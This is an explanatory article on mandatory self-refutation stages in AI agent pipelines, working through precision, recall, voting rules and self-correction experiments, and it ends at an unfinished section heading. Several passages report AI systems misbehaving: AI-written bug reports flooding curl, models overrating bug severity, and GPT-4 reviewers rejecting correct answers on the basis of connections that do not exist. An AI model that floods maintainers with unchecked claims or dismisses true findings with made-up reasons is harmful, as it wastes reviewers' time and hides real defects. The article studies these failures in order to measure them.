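# Mandatory self-refutation stages in AI agent pipelines: do they improve precision?

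## What a self-refutation stage is and how to tell whether it works

An AI agent pipeline is a program that runs one or more language models through a series of steps, usually with tools like a file reader or a test runner, to produce findings such as suspected bugs in a codebase, answers to questions, or claims in a research summary. Some pipelines include a *self-refutation stage*, in which a model tries to disprove each finding before any person sees it. "Self" refers to the whole system, so the model that tries to disprove a finding need not be the one that produced it. The stage is meant to make the surviving findings more reliable, but some of the discarded ones may have been true.

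Such stages exist because models produce plausible findings faster than people can check them. A well-documented case is curl, a free program and library for transferring data over the internet, which has billions of installations and a small team of maintainers. From April 2019 the project paid people who reported vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker can exploit. By the time the payments ended on January 31, 2026, AI-written submissions had pushed the share of reports that were real vulnerabilities below 5%, according to *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026), a paper about a bug-finding pipeline with several refutation steps. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that he ended the payments to reduce "terror reporting". curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still rules out rewards of any kind.

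A bad report takes a few minutes to make and much longer to dismiss. curl's security team had seven members in September 2025, when it received three or four reports a week. Assessing each one took from hours to several days and usually occupied more than one person, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025).

The load did not fall after the closure, but the kind of report changed. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April 2026 reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and the confirmed share had climbed back to 15 or 16%. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he wrote that made-up reports had almost disappeared since that spring, leaving a large number of mostly accurate ones. In his weekly letter of October 24, 2026, he counted about ten new reports a day and wrote that sorting them had taken most of his week.

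This trouble also occurs outside software. The computer scientist Donald Knuth, who has welcomed reports of errors in his books for more than fifty years, stopped looking at those submitted after November 25, 2026. Knuth explained in *Moratorium* that reports were coming in faster than he could read them, and that most of the recent ones repeated errors other readers had already sent in. A refutation stage would not have helped him much with these duplicates, because they were still true.

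### One finding on its way through

Suppose a pipeline audits an image library (an invented example). A model reads the code and produces a *candidate finding*, a claim that the pipeline has generated but not yet reported. The claim is that the function reading a picture's comment field copies `length` bytes into a 4,096-byte buffer without checking `length` first, so a crafted picture can overwrite memory.

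The pipeline passes this claim to a *refuter*, which is a second model, or another call to the same model, instructed to disprove it. The refuter works in a *fresh context*, a new session that does not contain the reasoning behind the claim. It looks for anything that would make the claim false, such as a check elsewhere in the code or a path that no attacker can reach. It finds that the only function that calls the copying code rejects any picture whose `length` is over 4,096. The refuter therefore drops the candidate, a decision called a *kill*. The pipeline stores the verdict with its reason, and the comment field never appears in the report.

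Whether the refuter was right to reject the candidate depends on the type of `length`. If the program stores `length` as an unsigned number, the check holds and the candidate was false. If `length` can be negative, a crafted file can set it to −1. That is not over 4,096, so the file passes the check, and the copying routine then treats the same bits as an enormous positive number. In that case the bug is real, and the refuter has rejected it with a convincing argument. A more careful refuter would have looked at the type, failed to disprove the claim and let it through to the report. So would one that fed the library such a file and saw it crash. The crash is *external evidence*, information that the model did not generate by reasoning alone. A proof checker's output, a retrieved document and a recalculation also count.

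Real pipelines follow a similar order. At the internet company Cloudflare, validators try to disprove what "hunter" agents have found, and a fresh agent later checks the surviving findings against the source code again. The bank Capital One describes every flaw flagged by its VulnHunter tool as one it "has tried and failed to rule out", in a release quoted in PYMNTS's *Capital One Debuts Open-Source Agentic Security Tool VulnHunter*. That is a fair description of survival, which is weaker than proof, since a refuter may fail because it is poor rather than because the finding is true.

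The stage is *mandatory* if no finding can enter the report without passing it. Every candidate then gets a recorded verdict, including those that looked too obvious to need one. For example, the security firm Trail of Bits publishes a set of instructions for the coding agent Claude Code called *False Positive Check*. Each suspected bug must end with a verdict of true or false and documented evidence, and the closing summary must count both verdicts. The instructions also list excuses that the model must reject. One is that skipping the full check would be more efficient. Another is "This is clearly critical", which the firm rejects because language models tend to see bugs and overrate their severity. If the check were optional, the model would be most likely to skip it for the candidates it felt sure about, even though the stage is meant to catch confident mistakes.

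A mandatory stage checks every candidate, but the standard for passing can vary. Agarwal's pipeline requires a practical test before a candidate goes to a maintainer, yet a candidate with a strong theoretical argument and no test result can still advance provisionally to the last stage, with a flag.

### Revising, filtering and labelling

The word "self-critique" covers three operations that have different effects on a list of findings.

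To revise, a model gives an answer, criticises it and writes a new one. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi et al., 2024) describes self-correction as this sequence of response, feedback and refinement. Revision without new outside information is called *intrinsic self-correction*. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) defined that term after objecting that "self-correction" was being used to mean different things.

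A revision can correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one, so researchers count changes in both directions. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, critique and revise its answers to multiple-choice questions from a hard reasoning benchmark. Accuracy barely changed, from 35% to 34.5%, because 12.75% of the answers went from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. On logic problems whose solutions the model could check against explicit conditions, 17.9% of the answers went from wrong to right and none went from right to wrong.

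Labelling keeps the finding and attaches a degree of confidence to it. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) asked five small open models, of 1 to 8 billion parameters, whether their own multiple-choice answers were correct, and used the probability each model gave to "True" as the label. Labels become a filter once someone picks a cut-off and withholds every finding below it. Anthropic's code-scanning tool, *Claude Security*, both filters and labels. It removes findings that it classifies as false and puts confidence ratings on the rest.

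A self-refutation stage is a filter, meaning that it keeps or drops each candidate without changing it. A *judge*, a model asked for a verdict on a candidate without being told to attack it, is also a filter, so it is the natural comparison for a refuter. Only filtering can make a report more reliable purely by deletion. Any true findings left in the report were already there, and fewer false ones remain, so a filter can never add a true finding that the earlier steps missed.

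Experiments in which models revise their answers are only partly relevant to refutation stages. When a model abandons a right answer, the mistake is similar to a refuter rejecting a true finding. But when a model corrects a wrong answer, it does something a refutation stage can't, since that stage can at best remove the answer.

### Counting what the stage does

In a hypothetical example, a pipeline produces 100 candidate bug reports for a codebase with 40 real bugs. Thirty of the reports are true, each identifying a different bug, and 70 are false. The refuter then reviews all 100.

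| | True candidates | False candidates | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Killed | 6 | 56 | 62 |
| Reported | 24 | 14 | 38 |

*Precision* is the share of reported findings that are true. The self-refutation stage raises it from 30% to 63% (24 of 38). *Recall* is the share of all real bugs that get reported, and the stage lowers it from 75% (30 of 40) to 60% (24 of 40). The 40 includes ten bugs that the pipeline never noticed.

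Two further figures describe the refuter. The *true-kill rate*, *k*, is the share of false candidates that the stage drops, here 56 of 70, or 80%. The *false-kill rate*, *f*, is the share of true candidates that it drops, here 6 of 30, or 20%. "True" and "false" in these names describe the kill, not the candidate.

The overall kill rate, 62 out of 100, is the easiest number to collect, but on its own it is almost no evidence of whether the stage works. Rejecting 62 candidates at random would give the same kill rate and leave precision at about 30%. Agarwal's pipeline killed about 79% of roughly 171 candidates. An excellent refuter could produce that figure, but so could one that rejects candidates indiscriminately, and Agarwal states that the method "does not measure recall".

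A refuter or judge can also be strict without being good at telling true candidates from false ones. That ability is its *discrimination*, and its *threshold* is how much doubt it needs before it rejects a candidate. A prompt to "reject if you have any doubt" lowers the threshold, which tends to raise both *k* and *f* even if discrimination doesn't change.

Discrimination varied widely in Phalod's experiment, which measured the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. Qwen-7B's self-check reached 89% on a set of difficult reasoning and knowledge questions, while a DeepSeek model of similar size got 49% on questions built around common misconceptions. No threshold can make that second self-check a useful filter. These models are very small by the standards of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence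 of how current ones would do.

### Which way is "positive"?

From here on, a *positive* is a candidate that is true and worth reporting. A false positive is a false candidate that gets into the report, and a false negative is a true finding that is left out.

Many papers instead calculate precision over the findings the verifier rejects. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), which evaluates a system that answers questions from European heart-disease guidelines, defines the verifier's "precision" as the share of its refutations that an audit confirmed as real errors. For the invented codebase above, that would be 56 of 62 refutations, or 90%, which is much higher than the 63% of reported findings that are true. The paper measures "recall" over 59 errors that experts confirmed, all from questions the pipeline had flagged at some point,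 because the audit covered only those. It adds a separate expert probe to estimate how many errors remained among the accepted claims.

The direction of an error matters most when someone applies a result from code review to refutation. A reviewer that wrongly rejects a correct function creates a false bug report, which lowers precision, while a refuter that wrongly rejects a true bug report loses a real bug, which lowers recall. An experiment in which harsh prompts lead reviewers to condemn good code is therefore no evidence that a harsh refuter lets false reports through. It may suggest that a harsh refuter would reject true reports, but that depends on why the model condemned the code. A model that rejects whatever it is shown would reject too many reports, but one that sees bugs everywhere would reject too few, because it would believe the reported bugs are real.

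"Worth reporting" also needs a definition. In November 2026 curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects. According to Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not even bugs and one as completely wrong. Precision was 11% if a true finding has to be a vulnerability and 91% if it only has to be a genuine defect. curl had also recently tightened its criteria for the lowest severity level, so some of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports a smaller gap. People assessed 1,752 findings that its Mythos Preview model had rated high or critical, and 90.6% were valid, but only 62.4% were as severe as the model had estimated. A precision figure therefore means little until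 one knows whether the refuter was told to disprove that a defect exists or that it is dangerous.

No single kind of evidence answers the whole question. Arithmetic shows what precision results from a given *k* and *f*, but those two values have to be measured. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of a prompt or a fresh context, but many study revising or judging, where errors have different consequences. Comparisons on labelled findings measure *k* and *f* directly, but only for one model and one set of candidates, and they are only as accurate as the labels. Reports from real use show whether maintainers accept the findings that survive, but they rarely include a run without the stage, and hardly anyone goes back to check the findings it rejected.

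## When deleting findings raises precision: the arithmetic

Let *p* be the share of candidates that are true before the stage, which would also be the report's precision with no filter at all. The refuter spares a share 1 − *f* of the true candidates and lets through a share 1 − *k* of the false ones. Precision after the stage is therefore:

precision after = *p*(1 − *f*) / [*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *k*)]

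The rule is easier to use when written as odds, the number of true candidates for each false one. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a mathematical treatment of building reliable systems from unreliable parts, proves that a check multiplies these odds by a fixed number. In terms of *k* and *f*, the multiplier is (1 − *f*)/(1 − *k*).

Precision therefore rises exactly when *k* is greater than *f*, as long as the list contains both true and false candidates. Random deletion leaves precision unchanged because *k* equals *f*. If *k* is smaller than *f*, the stage lowers precision.

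A refuter raises precision whenever it removes a larger share of the false findings than of the true ones, which is an easy condition to meet. If 30 of 100 findings are true, a refuter that removes 35% of the false ones and 30% of the true ones raises precision only from 30% to about 32%, and it discards nine true findings.

A better refuter, with *k* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1, has a multiplier of 4.5. If 30 of 100 candidates are true, it keeps 27 true findings and 14 false ones. Precision rises from 30% to 66%, and three true findings are lost. If 95 of 100 candidates are true, the same refuter removes four of the five false findings and, on average, 9.5 true ones. Precision still rises, from 95% to 98.8%, but the stage discards more than two true findings for every false one.

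At the other extreme, true findings can be so rare that even an excellent check leaves mostly false ones. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of the security company XBOW made this point in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* at the 2025 Black Hat conference, using the standard example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Only about 1% of the people who test positive are ill. Likewise, if one candidate in 10,000 is a real vulnerability, only about 1% of the findings kept by a refuter with *k* = 0.99 and *f* = 0.01 would be real, even though the refuter multiplies the odds that a finding is real by 99.

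Realistic values of *k* and *f* can vary widely. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of errors in the automatic checkers used to train models, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of maths problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. It also cites a small scoring model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. On a list of 100 findings, 30 of them true, the lenient checker would keep 25 true findings and give 52% precision, while the strict one would keep 18 and give 93%. This is not a fair comparison of the two models, because the tests used different material and the wrong answers in the second were artificial.

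A refuter's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether it raises precision. On the list that is 95% true, the refuter with *k* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1 raises precision but gives the right verdict on 89.5 candidates in 100. A check that passes everything is right on 95 and leaves precision unchanged. For this reason, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, proposed measuring "verifier gain", which is precision after the check minus the share of candidates that were true before it. This refuter's gain is 36 points on the list that is 30% true and about 4 on the list that is 95% true.

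Verifier gain doesn't count the true findings that the verifier wrongly rejects. This matters little in the setting that Lu and colleagues studied, because their system keeps generating answers until the verifier accepts one, so rejecting a right answer usually only leads to another attempt. Much of the theory of verification assumes a loop like this. In a pipeline that reports bugs, however, a real bug that the refuter rejects stays out of the report unless the pipeline happens to find it again.

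### When the trade is worth making

Whether the loss is acceptable depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *R* be the cost of reporting a false finding and *M* the cost of missing a true one. For each candidate that goes in, the stage saves (1 − *p*)*kR* on average and loses *pfM*. Leaving aside the cost of running it, the stage pays for itself when

*M*/*R* < (1 − *p*)*k* / (*pf*)

For the list in which 30% of findings are true, the right-hand side is 56/3, or about 19, so the stage is worth having unless missing a real bug is more than 19 times as bad as sending someone a false report. For the list in which 95% are true, the right-hand side is 4/9.5, or about 0.42, so the stage is worth having only if a false report is at least 2.4 times as bad as a missed bug. Those priorities would be unusual for a security team, though perhaps not for a newspaper that checks accusations before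 printing them.

A refutation stage can stop being worth having when the model that produces the candidates improves. If a missed finding is as bad as a false report, the refuter in the example is worth having only while fewer than 89% of the candidates are true. If a missed finding is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 44%. curl's reports show how quickly *p* can change. When the bounty ended, roughly 5% of reports were real vulnerabilities. At that share, this refuter would be worth having unless a missed vulnerability was more than 152 times as bad as a false report. A few months later the confirmed share was 16%, which lowers the limit to 42 times.

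The condition can also hold for a refuter that works no better than chance. When *k* equals *f*, the condition reduces to *pM* < (1 − *p*)*R*, which means that the burden of reading the list outweighs the list's value. The simplest remedy is then to delete the whole list, which doesn't require a refuter.

The same calculation applies to making an existing stage stricter. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five models audited restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the customer's requirements. When a recommendation came with a detailed account of how it had supposedly been checked, the models rejected seven more bad recommendations and 105 more good ones per 1,000. The extra rejections were therefore worthwhile only if accepting a bad recommendation was at least 15 times as bad as rejecting a good one.

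If the refuter can give a reliable probability *q* that a candidate is true, the pipeline can decide separately whether to report each candidate. It should report a candidate when *qM* > (1 − *q*)*R*, or equivalently when *q* > *R*/(*R* + *M*). *Maestro Order* (Aksu, 2026), a design for a system of solvers and checkers, uses a threshold of this kind after adjusting the models' raw scores to match how often the models are right. If a missed finding is ten times as bad as a false report, the threshold is about 9%. The refuter should then reject only candidates it considers more than 91% likely to be false, which is almost the opposite of an instruction to reject on any doubt.

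### Adding more refuters

Many pipelines use several refuters and need a rule for combining their verdicts. Suppose three refuters each have *k* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1, and make mistakes independently of one another. If any one of them can kill a candidate, a true candidate survives all three with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, and a false one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. The table shows the outcome for 100 candidates, of which 30 are true.

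| Who must reject | *k* | *f* | True findings kept | False findings kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One refuter alone | 80% | 10% | 27 | 14 | 66% |
| Any of three | 99.2% | 27.1% | 21.9 | 0.6 | 97.5% |
| At least two of three | 89.6% | 2.8% | 29.2 | 7.3 | 80% |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.1% | 30.0 | 34.2 | 47% |

The any-kill rule removes almost all false findings but also deletes eight true ones. Majority voting leaves fewer false findings than a single refuter and loses fewer true ones. If every refuter must agree before a finding is deleted, true findings are safe, but precision is lower than with one refuter.

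However, majority voting helps only with errors that each refuter catches more than half the time. If each refuter has a 30% chance of noticing a subtle flaw, a majority of three will catch it 22% of the time, and the any-kill rule will catch it 66% of the time. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in olympiad proofs in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. Majority voting over repeated checks hardly improved error detection, while rejecting a proof as soon as any check found a flaw improved it steadily.

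These results depend on the refuters making independent errors. If all three make identical mistakes, every row of the table gives the same result as the first, and the pipeline runs three refuters to get one opinion. In Aksu's simulation in *Maestro Order*, two independent checks raised reliability from 55% to 98%, and four raised it to 99.9%.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) calculates how precision changes when checks make correlated errors. The example assumes that half the candidates are true and that each check rejects 70% of the false ones and none of the true ones. If errors were independent, precision would be 97.4% after three checks and 99.9994% after ten. With a correlation of 0.3 between two verdicts on the same false candidate, it would be 91.3% and 98.2%. Precision rises more slowly because the false candidates that pass the early checks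 are mostly ones that this kind of checker tends to miss, so later checks face a harder set. The correlation between real models' errors has to be measured experimentally.

Some false candidates may also escape every refuter of a given kind. Han shows that such a blind spot caps precision no matter how many checks are run. If 30% of the candidates on a list are true and the blind spot covers 10% of the false ones, precision cannot exceed 81%, even if the refuters never delete a true finding.

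When refuters also kill some true candidates, adding more refuters can eventually lower precision. If the blind spot stays the same and each refuter again kills 80% of false candidates overall and 10% of true ones, at random, then seven false candidates survive every refuter, while each added refuter removes a tenth of the remaining true ones. Under the any-kill rule, precision is 66% with one refuter and 76% with two, then starts to fall. It is 60% with ten refuters. With 25 it is 24%, which is lower than with no refutation stage. Han proves more generally that a refuter that is clearly useful on average can still ruin the list if the pipeline applies it often enough.

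Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) compared the three rules in *HALLMARK*, a benchmark of programs that look for invented citations. They looked up each reference in three databases of academic papers. A failed lookup works like a refuter's vote against the reference. Rejecting a reference when any database lacked it removed 83.5% of the invented references and 72.9% of the real ones. A majority rule removed 41.7% and 20.1%, and a unanimous rule 25.1% and 4.9%. The any-kill rule removed so many real references because real papers are often missing from one of the databases.

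On a list that is half real, the any-kill rule would still give the highest precision among the surviving references, at 62%, compared with 58% for the majority rule and 56% for the unanimity rule. But Kim and colleagues put the share of invented citations in actual submissions at around 2%. At that rate, in a list of 100 references, the any-kill rule would reject about 71 of the 98 real ones and remove an average of 1.7 of the two fakes. Their lookup compared only titles, so the ordering of the rules is more reliable than the exact percentages.

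### A better refuter or only a stricter one?

Signal detection theory separates discrimination from threshold. In this model, the refuter gives each candidate a doubt score and kills it if the score exceeds a cut-off. False candidates score higher on average, but the scores of true and false candidates overlap. *d′* ("d-prime") measures discrimination as the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. *c* measures the threshold as the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the averages. It is positive when the cut-off is above the midpoint, which makes the refuter less likely to kill a given candidate, and negative when the cut-off is below it.

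If doubt follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, both numbers can be calculated from *k* and *f*. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas, which for a refuter become

*d′* = z(*k*) − z(*f*)

*c* = −½ [z(*k*) + z(*f*)]

Here z converts a share into standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. The refuter with *k* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1 therefore has a *d′* of 2.12 and a *c* of 0.22. The next table compares this refuter with three invented alternatives, again on 100 candidates of which 30 are true.

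| Refuter | *d′* | *c* | *k* | *f* | True kept | False kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.12 | 0.22 | 80% | 10% | 27 | 14 | 66% |
| Equally good, stricter | 2.12 | −0.56 | 95% | 31% | 20.7 | 3.7 | 85% |
| Better | 2.77 | −0.10 | 93% | 10% | 27 | 4.8 | 85% |
| Poor, extremely strict | 1.00 | −2.23 | 99.7% | 96% | 1.25 | 0.22 | 85% |

All three alternatives raise precision from 66% to 85%. One distinguishes true findings from false ones better, and it loses no more true findings than the original. Another only rejects findings more readily. The poor refuter rejects nearly everything, leaving one or two findings in the report. In this model, a refuter that discriminates even slightly can reach any precision short of 100% if it is strict enough.

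A jump in precision after adding a refuter therefore doesn't show that the refuter is any good. Readers can judge that from the number of candidates and the precision before and after the stage. Suppose 30 of 100 candidates are true. If 24.4 candidates survive and 85% of those are true, 20.7 true findings remain, so the refuter has deleted 31% of the true findings (*f* = 31%).

The same formulas apply to the voting rules. With three independent refuters, *d′* is between 3.0 and 3.2 under all three rules, compared with 2.12 for one refuter, while *c* ranges from −0.90 for any-kill to 1.53 for unanimity. Adding independent refuters improves discrimination, and the voting rule mostly sets the threshold.

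Real models can differ in threshold while discriminating about equally well. Dong and colleagues compared how two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, decided whether a request needed a tool. Their balanced accuracy was almost the same (65% and 64%), but one rarely called the tool and the other called it most of the time. Further training then moved the threshold in four models without significantly changing discrimination. The restaurant auditors in Chen and colleagues' experiment shifted in a similar way. As the accounts attached to the recommendations became more elaborate, *c* went from −0.94 to −1.58 and accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, while *d′* stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. Someone who saw only the accuracy would have concluded that the auditors had become less able.

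The any-kill method of Huang and colleagues is harder to interpret. On 1,000 graded proofs, GPT-5-mini caught about 66% of the faulty ones with a single check and 82% with up to seven checks on smaller and smaller parts of the proof. The share of valid proofs it rejected rose from 8% to 15%. By the formulas above, *d′* went from 1.80 to 1.94 and *c* from 0.49 to 0.07, so most of the change looks like added strictness. However, the researchers reread 20 supposedly valid proofs that GPT-5-mini had rejected, and ten contained critical errors that the human graders had missed. The model's real false-kill rate was probably lower than 15%, and the improvement in discrimination larger than it seems. By contrast, 18 of 20 rejections by a much smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, were nonsense.

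*d′* assumes that the two groups have equal spread. When one group varies more than the other, *d′* changes with the threshold, although it is meant to stay constant. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a corrected measure for that case, as well as the area under the ROC curve, which does not assume bell curves. Phalod used that area to score small models' checks of their own answers. A *d′* of 2.12 corresponds to an area of about 93%.

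### Capping the loss of true findings

Since precision alone rewards strictness, a sensible target has to limit the loss of true findings explicitly. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, propose such a target for scientific problems where AI systems produce candidate solutions faster than experts can read them. They start from the number of candidates an expert has to review for each valid solution that survives:

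reviews per valid solution = 1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *k*) / [*p*(1 − *f*)]

The number of findings an expert must review for each true one is 1 divided by precision, so it shows how much work a refuter saves. Take a refuter that deletes 80% of false findings (*k* = 0.8) and 10% of true ones (*f* = 0.1). On the list that is 30% true, it cuts the reviews per true finding from 3.3 to 1.5. On the list that is 95% true, it cuts them only from 1.05 to 1.01, which saves the expert almost no work.

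Minimising this cost without a constraint would again favour a refuter that rejects nearly everything. Nie and colleagues therefore fix a tolerance τ, the largest share of valid solutions they are willing to lose, and seek the highest *k* subject to *f* ≤ τ, which they call one-sided verification. With τ at 5%, at least 95% of the valid solutions must reach the expert, and the best verifier is the one that meets this condition while removing the most invalid solutions.

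The idea applies the Neyman–Pearson criterion from statistics, which maximises detections under a cap on false alarms. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* gives the classical solution. For each case, one calculates how much more probable the evidence would be if the candidate were false than if it were true, and rejects the candidate when that ratio exceeds a cut-off chosen to respect the cap. Unlike the break-even condition, this doesn't require an estimate of how harmful a missed finding is. Someone still has to choose τ, however, and choosing 1% rather than 10% is an implicit judgement about how much missed findings matter.

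Moving the cut-off only trades *k* against *f*. To get a higher *k* under the same cap, the verifier has to be better at telling true findings from false ones. Nie and colleagues attempt this with OSVerify, which checks each alleged error separately.

Their baseline results also show that no voting rule is safe on every set of proofs. They collected 16 verdicts on each proof from GPT-5-mini. On Hard2Verify, a set of competition problems, the any-kill rule removed 83% of the invalid proofs without losing any valid ones, while requiring all 16 verdicts to agree removed only 51%. On a set of research-level proofs, the any-kill rule lost more than 10% of the valid ones in every trial, so it was unusable under any of the caps they tried. Requiring unanimity removed 32% of the invalid proofs under a 5% cap, and choosing the best number of votes removed 43%. They chose that number on the same proofs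 they tested it on, so the 43% is somewhat inflated.

To check a pipeline's cap, a team can run findings known to be true, such as confirmed past bugs, through the refuter. It doesn't need to label any false candidates, because *f* depends only on true ones. If the refuter keeps all of 20 known bugs, its false-kill rate could still easily be 10%. It takes about 59 known bugs, with none rejected, to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%.

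## Experiments on self-correction without outside information

Values of *k* and *f* have to come from experiments. The oldest relevant experiments test intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its own answer without outside information. Researchers have mostly used maths problems, puzzles and multiple-choice questions because the answers are easy to mark.

### The claims of 2023 and the rerun

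Two methods from 2023 made self-correction popular. In Self-Refine, from Aman Madaan and colleagues, a model writes a draft, comments on it and uses the comments to rewrite it. In Reflexion, from Noah Shinn and colleagues, an agent writes a note about why an attempt failed and reads it before trying again. Both teams were optimistic, and Shinn and colleagues described self-reflection as "extremely useful to learn complex tasks over a handful of trials" (quoted in Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*).

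*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* is the best-known reply. A team from Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois posted it in October 2023 and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2024. The team used three separate prompts to have each model answer a question, review its answer and write feedback, then answer again using the feedback, with up to two rounds of review. The questions came from GSM8K (school maths problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple choice) and HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts, which the models had to answer from memory). GPT-3.5 answered more than 1,200 questions each from GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, while the other models answered samples of 200. The HotpotQA set had 100 questions.

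The team ran two versions of the experiment. In one, a program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the review as soon as they matched, as in the Reflexion experiments. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Questions | First answer | After two reviews | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
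| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 90.0 | – |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 83.0 | – |
| Llama-2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 36.5 | – |
| Llama-2 70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 36.5 | – |

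Every gain depended on the answer key. The review stopped once an answer matched the key, so the model couldn't change a right answer to a wrong one. The key also showed the model when an answer was wrong, which is a large hint on a multiple-choice question. CommonSenseQA has five options, and GPT-3.5 initially got 24.2% of the questions wrong. Two more attempts, picked at random from the options it hadn't tried, would have corrected half of those and raised the score to 87.9%. The actual score was 89.7%, so nearly all of the improvement could have happened without any useful criticism.

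When GPT-3.5 reviewed its CommonSenseQA answers once without the answer key, its accuracy dropped to 38.1%. This means that almost half of its right answers, at minimum, became wrong. The team attributes the drop to the test's plausible wrong options, saying that a request to reconsider pushes the model towards one of them. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer 74.7% of the time, and when it changed an answer, it more often went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo changed their answers less. GPT-4-Turbo lost two or three questions out of 200, which could easily be chance.

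Self-Refine had a different problem in one of its tests, where the feedback prompt explained the task better than the first prompt did. The model had to write text using every concept on a list, and self-correction raised the score from 44% to 67%. When the DeepMind team put the full instructions into the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

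These results come from models such as Llama-2, which are outdated in late 2026, so the size of the losses is weak evidence about current models. But the two flaws in the earlier experiments, a hidden answer key and a weak first attempt, can inflate results with any model.

### Finding an error and fixing it

A model can fail to correct itself because it doesn't notice its mistake or because it can't repair it. A refuter only needs to notice mistakes. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested the two abilities separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects that people swap. Annotators without special expertise marked the first wrong step (a program did most of this for one task), and they agreed almost perfectly.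 Five models then had to identify that step or report that there was no mistake. The best, GPT-4, was right 52.9% of the time.

Repair went better. The researchers told PaLM 2 where its mistake was and had it redo the solution from that point. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. Some of that improvement came from having a second attempt, since restarting from a random step corrected between 5% and 22%. Restarting from the mistake was still 1.7 to 3.5 times as likely to correct the answer as restarting from a random step.

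A refuter only has to judge correctly whether the whole solution is right, without locating the faulty step. Tyen and colleagues also measured this, using weighted F1. Most of the solutions were wrong, so calling every one wrong would score 78. GPT-4, judging each step in turn, scored between 76 and 86. They also noticed that models raised more false alarms on error-free solutions when they judged every step separately. Each extra check is another chance for a false alarm, as it is with several refuters under the any-kill rule.

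Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati looked at what such verdicts do inside a loop. GPT-4 proposed a solution, a second GPT-4 prompt judged and criticised it, and the first prompt tried again with the criticism, for up to 15 rounds. They used puzzles whose solutions a program can check with certainty:

- Game of 24, which asks for a sum that combines four numbers to make 24
- graph colouring, which asks for colours on a network so that no two connected points match
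- Blocksworld, which asks for a plan to stack blocks
- Mystery Blocksworld, the same planning problem with the words disguised

The table shows the percentage of 100 problems solved.

| Task | Single answer | GPT-4 as reviewer | Program as reviewer | 15 fresh tries, program picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 68 |
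| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

When GPT-4 reviewed its own answers, performance fell on three of the four tasks. On graph colouring, it fell because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. In a separate test of its verdicts, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, and its criticisms often cited connections that didn't exist in the network. In Game of 24, it sometimes calculated that an expression equalled 24 but still marked it wrong.

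In the last column, GPT-4 got no feedback and answered the same question again until the program accepted an answer. It did about as well as it did with feedback. The improvement came from the program's reliable verdicts, which counts against the idea that criticism helps a model improve.

### When self-correction works

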